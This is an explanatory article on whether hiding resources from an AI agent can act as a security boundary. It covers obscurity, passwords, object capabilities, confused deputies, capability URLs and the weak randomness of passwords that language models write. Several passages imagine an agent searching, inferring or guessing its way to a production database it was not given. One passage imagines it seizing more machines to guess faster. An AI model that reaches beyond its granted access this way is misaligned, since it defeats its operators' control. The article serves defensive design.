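# Can keeping an AI agent ignorant of resources serve as a security boundary?

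## What it means to rely on an agent not knowing

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software. Anyone who deploys one has to keep it away from certain resources, including live systems, payment accounts and other customers' files. An easy way to do this is to leave a resource out of the agent's instructions and count on the agent being unable to use what it has never come across. A security boundary is a limit that a system enforces even against a party trying to cross it. Cryptographers asked whether secrecy could serve as one for army codebooks in the 1880s, and computer scientists asked the same about shared mainframes in the 1970s. Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI agents' ignorance comes from them.

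### One database, four protections

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to add a column to its test database, which holds made-up customer records. The production database, which holds the real records, is at another address that nobody gave the agent. Four arrangements could be keeping the agent out of the production database.

- **Unmentioned address.** The production database accepts every connection from inside the company's network. The agent stays out only because its instructions leave out where the database is.
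- **Random link.** The database answers at a web address containing a long string drawn at random. Whoever presents the address gets in.
- **Password check.** The address may be common knowledge in the company, but the server refuses anyone who cannot supply a password, and the agent has none.
- **No connection.** The agent's tools run on a machine with no path to the production database, so no request from the agent can arrive there, whatever it contains.

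When nothing goes wrong, the four look the same. The agent changes the test database and stops, leaving the real customers' records unchanged. The difference shows only when the agent learns a fact that its operator left out, which happens more easily than people might expect.

### How an agent comes to know things

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text, called the context, and produces more text. The context holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and a record of the task so far. The model cannot open a file or contact a database by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, checks its output for requests in an agreed format, such as to run a command or fetch a page. The harness carries out these requests and adds the results to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context. A task can take hundreds of these rounds.

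An agent can be said to know an address if the address is in its context or the model can produce it from training. Training supplies general facts, such as the default settings of common database products and how companies tend to label test and production machines. The prompt supplies whatever the operator chose to write. Everything else reaches the agent as it works. A settings file may list the production address a few lines below the test one, or a search of the company wiki may return a network diagram. The harness may load notes it saved in an earlier session, and another agent may include the address in a handover message.

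The prompt is the only source of the agent's context that the operator fully controls. To keep the production database's address out of the context, the company would have to keep it out of every file, page, note and message the agent's tools can reach. An agent that could read none of those would be little use for database work. So even if the agent doesn't know the address at one step of the task, the next tool result can reveal it.

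### Naming a thing and having power over it

Two terms make the four protections easier to tell apart. Designation means picking out a resource, for example by name, address or reference. Authority means the power to cause an effect on it, directly or through another program. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction to one school of access control, illustrates the difference with file paths. Anybody can type any string of characters, so anybody can designate any file. For that reason a path works well as a name but cannot by itself serve as permission. Mainstream operating systems keep the permission elsewhere, in a list of who may do what. (An object capability, a reference that carries the permission with it and that nobody can make from data alone, joins the two.)

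When the production database's address is merely left unmentioned, the agent already has authority over the database, as does every other program on the network, and lacks only the designation, the address that identifies it. With a password check, the agent can name the database, but the server will refuse it access without the password. A random link both identifies the resource and grants access to it. With no connection, the agent has no authority, and learning an address, password or link won't give it any.

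The words "or through another program" matter for that last case because the agent might be able to edit a script that another machine later runs against production. The agent would then have authority over production, even though its own machine has no path there. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines complete isolation as separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". That definition rules out this kind of indirect control, which a missing network cable does not prevent.

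Microsoft gives a working definition of "security boundary" in its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, last revised in May 2026. It defines a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and it intends to fix any sufficiently serious way across one. It separately lists "defense-in-depth" features, which help but have limits built into their design, and by default it does not fix bypasses of them. Address space layout randomization, which places the parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are, is on the second list. Microsoft therefore does not classify this way of hiding locations as a boundary. This is one vendor's repair policy and doesn't settle the theoretical question, but it shows how practitioners classify such protections when they have to commit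 money to the answer.

Obscurity is protection that depends on others not knowing a location, a naming pattern, a design or some other fact that isn't a randomly chosen secret. A resource whose address is never mentioned to the agent is protected purely by obscurity. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that MITRE updated in October 2026, describes the same fault as a mechanism that fails once someone knows its algorithms or "key data". Read literally, "key data" would include every password, which would make nearly all security obscurity. The older texts distinguish more clearly between obscurity and the use of secrets such as passwords.

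### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a military cipher system that many officers would share over a long period. Most are practical, such as that the system should suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use under stress. The second, now famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they wish.

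Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system (tables, codebooks, mechanical devices) and expressly excluded the key. He argued that even without traitors, a codebook held by many people could be lost in any engagement that one of them fought in, so he thought the army should adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

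Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second and third requirements together as a rule that any security system should keep its secrets few and easy to replace, because each secret is a place where the system can break. Kerckhoffs was less optimistic about replacing them. He considered the freedom to change keys at will essential, but warned that during a long campaign it is a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on. An enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every later message under the same key.

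Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers as "open design", one of eight design principles. They wrote that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on specific keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. They gave three reasons. Reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it. Sceptical users can check that the system is good enough before trusting it. And it is not realistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

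Real attackers often don't know a system's design, but hiding it from them adds very little secrecy. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) argues that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic, hence safe, and accurate in the long run, since people do find systems out. It also gives a way to measure ignorance of the design, which is to count the design as part of the key. If an interceptor doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type is a part of the key with three possible values. By comparison, the key of a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible values, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

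For Shannon, all secrecy comes from the sender having had other keys to choose from, so a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy. The same reasoning applies to hiding the production database's address from the agent. If the company names its machines in a predictable way, perhaps fifty addresses are plausible, and leaving the address out of the prompt protects the database about as well as a key with fifty possible values.

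### Why a password is not obscurity

A password is also a secret, but the distinction is still meaningful because a good password has three properties that an address or a design usually lacks.

A password is random, so the number of alternatives is enormous and nothing else indicates which one is right. It is also stored in few places. The people or programs that use it hold a copy, but the server doesn't have to. Saltzer and Schroeder already described systems that store only a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. An address, however, has to appear in settings files, logs and diagrams because other programs need it in order to work. A password is also replaceable. An administrator who fears a leak can issue a new one without changing the rest of the system, whereas moving a database means changing everything that connects to it.

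A password can lack any of these properties. Saltzer and Schroeder cited a study of some 300 user-chosen passwords. More than half were short enough to find by trying every possibility, or came from the owner's name or something close to the owner, such as a telephone number or birth date. By the definition above, a birth date used as a password is obscurity. MITRE's real-world examples include cryptographic keys written into a program's own code. Such a key may be perfectly random, but every copy of the program contains it, and replacing it requires a new release. The 1975 paper also points out a defect that randomness cannot fix, which is that using a password exposes it to anyone listening on the line.

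### Searching, inferring, guessing

An agent can come by a fact nobody told it in three ways, and each calls for a different defence.

Searching means finding a place where somebody wrote the fact down. Making a secret random doesn't protect it from searching, because an agent can copy forty random characters from a readable file as easily as the word "production". The only defence is to keep the secret out of anywhere the agent can read.

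Inferring means working the fact out from a pattern. If the test machine is called "orders-test", an agent can easily guess the production machine's name, even if it has opened no file that contains it. Inference can be powerful enough to break a cipher. A codebreaker can solve a substitution cipher on English text without trying all 4 × 10²⁶ keys, because the language has regular patterns, and Shannon calculated that about thirty letters are enough to leave a single solution. A properly random string prevents this kind of inference because it has no pattern to follow.

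Guessing means trying candidates until the system accepts one. Its success depends on how many candidates there are and how fast they can be tried. Saltzer and Schroeder used the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That may be enough against a person typing at a terminal, but a computer making a million attempts per second can try them all in under half a second. Limiting repeated attempts helps, as does making the secret longer, so a long random link can withstand guessing that would find a hostname in minutes.

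In practice, an agent may combine the three by reading one address, inferring the form of another and then trying a few variants. The same secret can also be discovered in more than one way. MITRE gives the example of a number that TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, uses when it opens a connection. An attacker can guess the number if it is predictable, or read it in transit if the traffic is unencrypted.

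### The full-disclosure test

The four protections can be sorted by whether they would still hold if the agent had the full design and every address. The design part of this test is close to MITRE's advice that designers ask whether knowing the code or design is enough to break the mechanism. The test also covers addresses because, with agents, the address may be what the operator withheld.

| Protection | Agent has the full design | Agent also has every address |
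|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned address | Weak: the naming pattern gives the address away | Fails |
| Random link | Holds | Fails: the address is the key |
| Password check | Holds | Holds, if the password is random and stays confined |
| No connection | Holds | Holds, even if the agent has the password too |

The random link passes Kerckhoffs's test, because an enemy with the complete plans still lacks the string. But it fails the stricter test, because the string is also an address, and software routinely copies, logs and forwards addresses. Whether a given link protects anything therefore depends on where the copies have gone, so people's habits matter as much as the mathematics.

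Leaving the production address out of the prompt makes the agent less likely to alter the wrong database by accident, but it fails outright as a security boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder described computers of their day that could not stop a determined user but had features for preventing mistakes, so any breach was probably deliberate. They thought it wrong to call that security. They also allowed that some of the protection a system needs can come from outside the computer, and gave "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" as examples. The company should leave the address out of the prompt and also put a password on the database.

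## Object capabilities: access that knowledge alone cannot give

A password protects the production database only until the agent finds a copy of the password. Cutting the connection avoids this weakness, but an agent that can reach nothing can do no work. Object capabilities make it possible to cut connections one resource at a time. A program that holds a reference to the test database but none to the production database can use the test database, and is as cut off from the production database as a machine with no network path to it.

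### From the C-list to the object-capability model

The idea dates from the 1960s, when many people's programs began to share one machine. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) described a supervisor, the core of an operating system, that would keep a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry in this "C-list" pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read or run it. To use an entry, a program gave the entry's index number, and the supervisor looked up the object and the permitted actions.

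An index number by itself gave a program no access. If a program used a number that had no entry, or tried to write to a segment that its entry marked as read-only, the supervisor suspended the process and reported a "sphere violation". Knowing a file's name was not enough either, because a program could look up a name only in a directory for which it already held a capability.

The design had one exception, an instruction called "link" that took any user's name and returned a capability for that user's top-level directory. The program could then collect whatever the owner had marked as free, so knowing a name was enough to get those files. Dennis and Van Horn intended this for sharing with everybody. For selective sharing, they proposed a longer procedure in which the lender's own program checked who was asking.

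The scheme depends on programs being unable to write their own entries. Levy (1984), in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, explains that a capability consists of an identifier and access rights, both stored as bits, so a program that could change those bits could forge access to any object. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes different ways that early builders guarded against this. A time-sharing system at MIT kept each C-list in memory that the program could neither examine nor change. The University of Chicago's "Magic Number Machine", begun in 1967 and never finished, had separate registers and memory segments for capabilities and for data, and it barred programs from using data operations on capabilities.

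In the early 2000s Mark Miller and several colleagues restated the design and defended it against critics who thought it too weak for serious security. They called it the object-capability model, partly because other mechanisms were already called "capabilities". An object capability covers one object, whereas "POSIX capabilities", for example, are a fixed set of administrator privileges, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the system.

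### How a program gets a reference

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), treats a running system as a graph. The points are objects, which can be anything from a file to a whole program, and the arrows are references. An object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. An object can come to hold a reference in four ways.

- *Initial conditions.* The object already holds the reference at the moment the analysis begins.
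- *Parenthood.* An object that creates another holds the only reference to it at that moment.
- *Endowment.* A creator can build references that it already holds into the new object.
- *Introduction.* An object can send a reference in a message, provided that it already holds that reference and also holds one to the recipient.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two parts of the graph, they can never become joined, because nothing can pass a reference between them. An analyst can therefore put an upper limit on what a program will ever reach by tracing references, without predicting what the program will do. Suppose a launcher starts a worker program with a reference to the test database. However intelligent the worker is, it can get a reference to the production database only if the launcher, the test database or something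 reachable from either of them has one and passes it on.

Knowing about an object doesn't give a program access to it, because the rules treat data and references as different things. Miller describes access to data as "knowledge limited", meaning that a program that can work out a number can have it, whether the number is 7 or somebody's private encryption key. But no operation turns a number or a string into a reference, so a program that knows an object's exact memory address still cannot use that address to send the object a message. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so Miller classes the language as outside the model.

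### Why the number 3 opens nothing

Unix and related systems, including Linux, provide a partial example of the model. When a process opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) adds an entry to a table for that process and returns the entry's position, a small integer called a file descriptor. Positions 0, 1 and 2 normally stand for standard input, output and error messages, so the first file a process opens often gets 3. When the process requests a read from 3, the kernel looks up position 3 in that process's table and reads the file listed there.

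If a second process learns that number and tries to read from 3, the kernel looks in that process's own table, where row 3 may hold a different file or nothing. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a process can't obtain a new object by guessing a descriptor. It must inherit the descriptor from the process that started it or receive it explicitly from another process, for example through a local socket. In both cases the kernel fills in the row, which it doesn't do when someone just sends the digit "3" in an email.

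Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), use two Unix commands to show what difference this makes. Both copy one file to another:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` command, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes two file names as strings, and `cp` opens the files. Because the user might name any file, `cp` needs permission to open all the user's files. In the `cat` command, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` two descriptors, which are the only access `cat` needs for the job.

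`cat` still has far more access than that, because Unix also lets it open any of the user's other files by name. Passing descriptors to a program therefore limits it only if something also stops it from opening files by name. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, has a mode called Capsicum in which a process gives up its user's general permissions and keeps only the descriptors it holds or later receives. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) also calls descriptors "nearly, but not quite" object capabilities, because ordinary access lists decide which processes can use the sockets that carry them.

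### Applying the rules to a language model

A language model can produce any text, so in Miller's terms it has access to all the data it can work out. But it cannot hold a reference, because its only output is text, so the harness has to hold the references and connect the model's words to them.

Suppose the harness keeps a table in which row 1 is an open connection to the test database and row 2 is a folder of scripts. When the model requests a query on resource 1, the harness sends the query over the connection in that row. If a request names resource 7, the harness finds no such row and returns an error, much as the 1966 supervisor would have reported a sphere violation. If the model writes the production database's exact address, nothing happens, because no tool accepts an address and the model can only select rows that already exist.

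This works only if the agent cannot write to the table and none of its other tools can bypass the table. If the harness loaded the table from a settings file in the agent's own scripts folder, the agent could add a row, which is the forgery that MIT's protected memory locations prevented. A command line that runs under an employee's account, on a machine with access to the company network, would let the agent bypass the table because it accepts any address the agent types.

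Under this arrangement, an agent also cannot give another agent access just by telling it a resource's number. If the first agent tells the second to use resource 1, the second agent's harness looks in its own table, where row 1 may refer to something harmless. To share access, a harness has to copy the row from the first agent's table to the second's. Ordinary software does the copying, and it can check, record or refuse each request.

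### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The employee's account in that example gives the agent ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to everything a program does without the program choosing which permission to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for any visitor who is allowed through. On Unix, a program that asks to open a file supplies only the file's name, with no credential. The kernel grants or refuses the request based on which user the program is running for. Under ambient authority, a program may therefore need only to learn a new name to reach a new resource.

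*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes, with inessential details changed, how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost billing records. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the operating system allowed it to write to anything in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one customer, who "came to know the name" of the billing file, gave it that name. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

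The customer had no permission to write to that file. But anyone who could run the compiler could write to the file through it, as long as they knew the file's name. Only users' ignorance of that name had been protecting the company's bills.

Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to put files there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whether it was using its own permission or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two permissions.

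Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources and could not keep the two apart. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer without a reference to the billing file could not pass one, and typing the file's name would have no effect. Hardy had an interest in promoting capabilities, being by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, but the logic of the example does not depend on that. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines freedom from such attacks and proves that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

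An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position, because it acts with its operator's permissions while taking file names, addresses and instructions from users, web pages and other agents. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents on the web will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

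Replacing ambient authority with separate credentials is only part of the remedy for confused deputies. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn that a program that tries all its keys until one fits can still become a confused deputy. A harness that automatically uses whichever stored credential makes a request succeed has this fault, because nobody has decided that the credential should be used for that request.

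### How strings and references spread

Confinement means limiting what a program can pass on to others. For years researchers cited a 1984 argument by the computer scientist W. E. Boebert as proof that capability systems couldn't provide it. In Boebert's example, a high-security program may read low-security memory but must not write there, since it could leak secrets that way. A low-security program has a capability to write to that memory and stores a copy of the capability there. The high-security program reads the copy and can then write to the memory too.

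Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that the attack works wherever a program can send capabilities through any channel that carries data, but reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. In such a system, the high-security program can read data from low-security memory but not capabilities, so it never receives the copied capability. The attack succeeds against a plain sparse capability, which is a string that grants access to whoever presents it. Some systems based on such strings have added controls to prevent the attack.

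The comparison below uses three of the tests from their paper. The middle column describes capabilities that behave like copyable physical keys.

| Test | Access lists | Copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey the authority to use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does passing on authority require an existing connection to the recipient? | Unspecified | No | Yes |

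Confinement depends on the last test, which some systems described as capability systems fail. Miller notes that CAL-TSS, built at Berkeley in the late 1960s, let a program give a capability to a recipient it had no access to.

An agent that has read a private sharing link can copy it into anything that carries text, such as a code comment, a support ticket, a search query or a message to another agent, and anyone who reads a copy can use it. If the agent instead refers to the resource by its row number in the harness's table, it can write "resource 1" in all the same places without giving readers access.

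Confining references does not stop information from spreading. An agent with permission to read customer records can copy them into a ticket, where people without a reference to the database can read them. Confining references also does not prevent one program from acting for another. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Bob lacks permission to read a password file, but Alice has permission and sends him copies. Likewise, an agent with no row for the production database may be able to send messages to a deployment agent that has one. If the deployment agent carries out whatever it receives, the first agent has authority over production without ever receiving a reference to it.

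### CHERI: the same separation in hardware

On a conventional processor, a program that produces an address in its memory can read or change what is there. Address space layout randomization hides addresses from an attacker. CHERI, a set of extensions to processor designs, instead makes knowing an address much less useful. The project behind CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, explained in January 2025 that a program also needs a valid capability covering the memory it tries to use. If arithmetic on a pointer produces another object's address, the processor stops the access, so an attacker can guess an address correctly and still be unable to read or change the memory there.

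CHERIoT extends the idea to network connections and message queues. Unix reuses descriptor numbers, so code that keeps an old number after a file closes may later read or write whatever that number now refers to. CHERIoT uses a sealed capability instead of a number. Any part of a program can pass it around, but only a component with the right permission can unseal and use it. When a connection closes, the capabilities for it stop working.

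The same post discusses a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, that let attackers trick it into overwriting important system files. Exchange identified files by path and wrote to them with broad ambient authority, as Hardy's compiler had decades earlier. CHERI hardware would not have stopped the attack, because no program touched memory it wasn't allowed to use. To prevent it, Exchange itself would have had to use references to particular directories.

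### Full disclosure

The agent can't use a resource that has no row in its own table, even if it has the harness's source code, the name and address of every machine, and a printout of the table, including the exact bits that represent each row. The printout is data, and no tool turns data into a row. Unlike a password, an object capability has no key that anyone could disclose, guess or need to replace.

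This result holds only inside the system that enforces the rules. The harness probably connected to the test database by sending a password over the network, and the database server will accept that password from anyone who can reach it. Even Miller's programming language, E, relies on secrets for communication between machines. E gives each object it shares over the network a large random number, which Miller calls a "Swiss number" after numbered Swiss bank accounts. A program on another machine reaches the object by presenting this number over an encrypted connection. E's network references are therefore sparse capabilities, and anyone who learns all the details of one can use it.

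### Where the protection runs out

Levy observes that a capability system is only as sound as the data structures that hold its protection information. If a bug in the kernel, the processor or the harness lets a program alter its own table, every protection that depends on that table fails. Programming languages can break the rules less visibly, through what Miller calls "magic names". These are words in a program's code that the system connects to a source of authority even though nobody passed a reference to it. Java has some, which is one reason Miller does not count it as an object-capability language. A harness would make the same mistake if one of its tools treated a certain word as the name of a live service. Miller and Shapiro do not analyze side channels, such as signals that one program sends to another by varying how long an operation takes.

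A system that enforces capabilities perfectly can still grant too much access. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the supervisor started every computation it created for a user with a capability for that user's entire top-level directory, so a faulty program could damage any of the user's files unless the user chose to run it in a more restricted setting. Passing a reference can also grant too much. Miller says that it gives the recipient "unconditional, full, and perpetual access". A standard remedy, which the computer scientist David Redell described in 1974, is to pass a reference to a small forwarding program instead. The forwarder relays messages to the real object until the object's owner switches it off. The owner can also limit it to certain requests, such as reads, but cannot take back anything the recipient has already read.

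Finally, no access rule can distinguish good uses of a reference from bad ones. An agent that needs to add a column to the test database needs permission to change it, and the same permission may let it delete every record. Narrower references reduce the possible damage, but someone must predict what the task will need. Where the company can't predict that, it may give the agent access to a whole folder or database server. The agent can then open anything there that it can find or name, so if a file in the folder holds the production password, the company is again relying on the agent not to come across it.

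## Unguessable addresses and the arithmetic of guessing

Machines can send each other only data over a network, so a server cannot pass an object capability to a remote program. It has to send a sparse capability instead, which is a string that is hard to forge because the server picks it at random from a space so large that valid strings are sparse within it.

### From Amoeba to sharing links

Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse describe an early design in *Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System* (1986). Their system, Amoeba, made a network of computers behave like a single one. The kernel on one machine could not guard a list of capabilities on another, so Amoeba left capabilities in the users' own memory. Programs could copy or alter them there, so Amoeba relied on making valid ones hard to guess.

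Each 128-bit capability had 48 bits to identify the server, 24 for the object, 8 for the permitted operations and 48 for a check number. When a server created an object, it chose a random check number, stored it in a table and put a copy in the owner's capability. When a request came in, the server looked up the object and compared the stored number with the one in the capability.

An owner might also want to lend read-only access. In one version of the scheme, the server combined its stored number with the reduced rights and ran the result through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, to produce a check number. If the borrower changed the rights from "read" to "write", the server would compute a different check number and reject the request.

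The Swiss numbers in Miller's language E work on the same principle. Cloud Atomic Lab's 2018 blog post *Distributed Capabilities via Cryptography* recommends 256 random bits, an encrypted connection and a comparison that always takes the same time. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so the delay could reveal how much of a guess was right. The post also points out that a holder has to reveal the number to use it, and might reveal it to an impostor. One remedy is to mix the number into the exchange that sets up the encrypted connection. The connection then succeeds only if both ends already have the number, and neither has to send it.

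*Web-key*, a 2008 paper by Close at Hewlett-Packard Labs, applied the idea to web addresses. Each permission that a web application grants gets its own random string in an https address. Close wanted this partly to prevent confused deputies. A browser normally attaches a user's login to every request it sends to a site, including requests triggered by a page on another site, so that page can use the user's authority without seeing the password. If the permission is in the address instead, the other page would have to know the address.

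Web addresses that work this way are now called capability URLs, and most people have used one. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a guidance document for the World Wide Web Consortium, gives Dropbox's password-reset links and Google Calendar's private addresses as examples. The server looks up the string in its table and may check that the link hasn't expired, but it doesn't check who sent the request.

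Developers are still working on the format. In *Bearer URIs RFC*, Thierry (2026) asked other capability developers about a draft specification for such addresses. One of them, Alan Karp, replied that the draft improved on Close's software but that secrets would still leak from the part of the request where the draft put them.

### The formula

Suppose a service draws its strings at random from all those of a given length in bits. The chance that one guess succeeds is the number of valid strings divided by the number of possible ones. Multiplying by the number of guesses gives the hits to expect:

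`expected hits = guesses × valid strings ÷ 2^bits`

Suppose a service has a million valid links and a guesser can try 10,000 strings a second. A six-character code of case-sensitive letters and digits has 62⁶ possible values, or about 57 billion. About one in 57,000 is valid, so the guesser gets a hit roughly every six seconds. If the links contain 128 random bits instead, the guesser makes about 3 × 10¹¹ guesses in a year and can expect about 10⁻²¹ hits.

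| String | Possible values | Guesses per hit | Time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six letters or digits | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 57,000 | 6 seconds |
| Ten letters or digits | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 years |
| 64 random bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 58 years |
| 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³² | 10²¹ years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, so ten extra bits are enough to offset a guesser who is a thousand times faster.

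The table gives the time to hit any of the million links. Finding one particular link would take a million times longer. In Amoeba, each request named its object, so a guess had to match that object's check number, however many other objects the server held. Finding a 48-bit check number at 10,000 guesses a second would take about 450 years on average.

Close considered 64 bits enough for many applications. For a service with fewer than a million permissions and a top speed of a thousand requests a second, Close calculated that an attacker would need 292 years for a 50% chance of a single hit. The formula gives an average of half a hit after that time, which is slightly different from a 50% chance because the average includes attackers who get more than one hit. The chance of at least one hit is about 39% after 292 years and reaches 50% after about 405. Tennison recommends at least 120 bits,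 and at that length the difference doesn't matter.

These calculations assume that the guesser must go through the server. Close explains that only the web application can tell a valid string from garbage, so every guess has to be a request, and a server can count, slow down or block requests. Someone who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can instead test guesses much faster on private machines.

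### Why intelligence does not help

A more intelligent agent is no better at guessing a truly random string. All possible strings are equally likely, so any list of a billion different guesses has the same chance of including a valid one, whether a superintelligent agent composed the list or a simple program counted up from zero. When the server refuses a guess, the guesser learns only that that string is wrong.

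The agent could use its intelligence to guess faster, for instance by getting control of more machines. But guessing a million times faster would only raise the expected number of hits in a year on the 128-bit links from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻¹⁵. It would do better to look for a copy of a link that somebody had left exposed, a risk the formula leaves out.

Better mathematics wouldn't help directly either, because the server only compares strings, so there is no equation to solve. Mathematics does matter when the server creates the string, usually with a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short unpredictable seed into a long output. The output is safe only while the seed stays secret and nobody finds a way to predict what the algorithm produces.

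Passwords that people choose are easier to guess than random strings of the same length, because people follow patterns that a model can learn. *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark of password-guessing models, tested several models on real passwords, and two of them guessed close to 40% and 50% of even the rare ones. The formula therefore applies only to random strings, and a string can look random without being so. A random string can also be short enough to guess.

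### Short links

In the mid-2010s, some services gave their long sharing links short aliases. Microsoft's file storage service, OneDrive, shared files through long addresses that could include a capability key, and it offered to shorten these addresses through bit.ly. Anyone who opened the short link was sent to the long one, key included, so an attacker only had to guess the short link, however long the key was.

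*Gone in Six Characters* (Georgiev and Shmatikov, 2016) reports a test of 100 million random six-character bit.ly codes, 42% of which were in use. A guesser needed about two tries per hit, compared with 57,000 in the example above, because bit.ly had issued billions of links rather than a million. Most hits had nothing to do with private files, but 19,524 led to OneDrive or SkyDrive, its earlier name.

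About 7% of the OneDrive accounts the researchers discovered had a folder that anyone could write to. OneDrive automatically copies files to its users' devices, so a stranger could have used those folders to spread malware. The addresses also followed a predictable structure, and a link to one file could expose others whose links the user had never shortened. The researchers recorded file names but did not analyze the contents.

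Google Maps used five-character codes, and 37.5% of the codes the researchers tried worked. Many led to directions between private homes and places such as hospitals or addiction clinics. The researchers could work out the name, address and age of a young woman from directions she had shared to a Planned Parenthood facility.

Google heard about the problem on 15 September 2015, and by 21 September its new map links had 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft replied that sharing through short links "appears by design". It removed the option in March 2016 but told the researchers that their analysis had played no role in the decision.

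Georgiev and Shmatikov recommended codes of ten characters or more. With the same number of codes in use, a guesser would have needed 35 million tries to hit a ten-character code, instead of two for a six-character code. One client making 2.6 requests a second, the rate that bit.ly tolerated over long periods, would have needed about five months. At 10,000 requests a second, it would have taken about an hour. Ten characters would therefore have been adequate for bit.ly only because it also limited the request rate.

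### Identifiers that are unique but not secret

Programmers often label records with a UUID, or universally unique identifier, which is designed to let many computers create labels without choosing the same one. A UUID is 128 bits long and is written as 32 digits and letters in groups separated by hyphens. It looks like a random secret, but it can be unique without being hard to guess.

UUIDs come in several versions. Version 1 combines a clock reading with an identifier for the machine. Versions 3 and 5 compute the UUID from a name, so the same name in the same namespace always gives the same result. Version 7 starts with the time in milliseconds and fills most of the rest with random data. Version 4 has six fixed bits and 122 random ones.

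The Internet Engineering Task Force's UUID specification, *RFC 9562* (2024), says that software should not assume UUIDs are hard to guess and must not use them as security capabilities, which it defines as "identifiers whose mere possession grants access". Tennison, by contrast, considers a version 4 UUID sufficient for a capability URL.

The arithmetic supports Tennison, since 122 random bits give far more values than a guesser could search. But the formula holds only if the bits are unpredictable, which the version number doesn't guarantee. The IETF only recommends a cryptographically secure generator, and allows an exception where none is available. A developer who receives a version 4 UUID from someone else's software can't tell how good the generator was. The specification is partly consistent with both views, since it also recommends version 4 for applications that need UUIDs for any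 security operation. A developer who controls the generator can create a separate random string for access and keep the UUID as a label.

### Secrets that a language model makes up

Agents increasingly set up databases and other services that need passwords. An agent can run a program to generate a random password, or the model can simply write something that looks random. The security company Irregular tested the second method in *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The answers looked strong, with a mixture of letters, digits and symbols, and common strength calculators rated one of them at about 100 bits. But the 50 answers contained only 30 distinct passwords, and one appeared 18 times.

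A 16-character random password of this kind would have about 98 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability that roughly indicates how many guesses it would take to find the password. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, based on how often each character appeared in each position. For a password generated by GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities the model assigned to each character and estimated about 20 bits, compared with 120 for a random password. Twenty bits corresponds to about a million guesses.

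Fifty passwords are a small sample, so the 27-bit figure is rough. Entropy is also an average, and for a security boundary the most likely string matters more. One string made up 36% of Claude's answers, so an attacker who tried that string first would have been right that often with a single guess.

The cause is how language models produce text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software picks one according to those probabilities. Training teaches the model to predict likely text, but a good password requires every character to be equally likely. A setting called temperature gives unlikely choices more weight, but Irregular found that raising it to the maximum for Claude made no clear difference, and the most common password still came up twice in ten tries.

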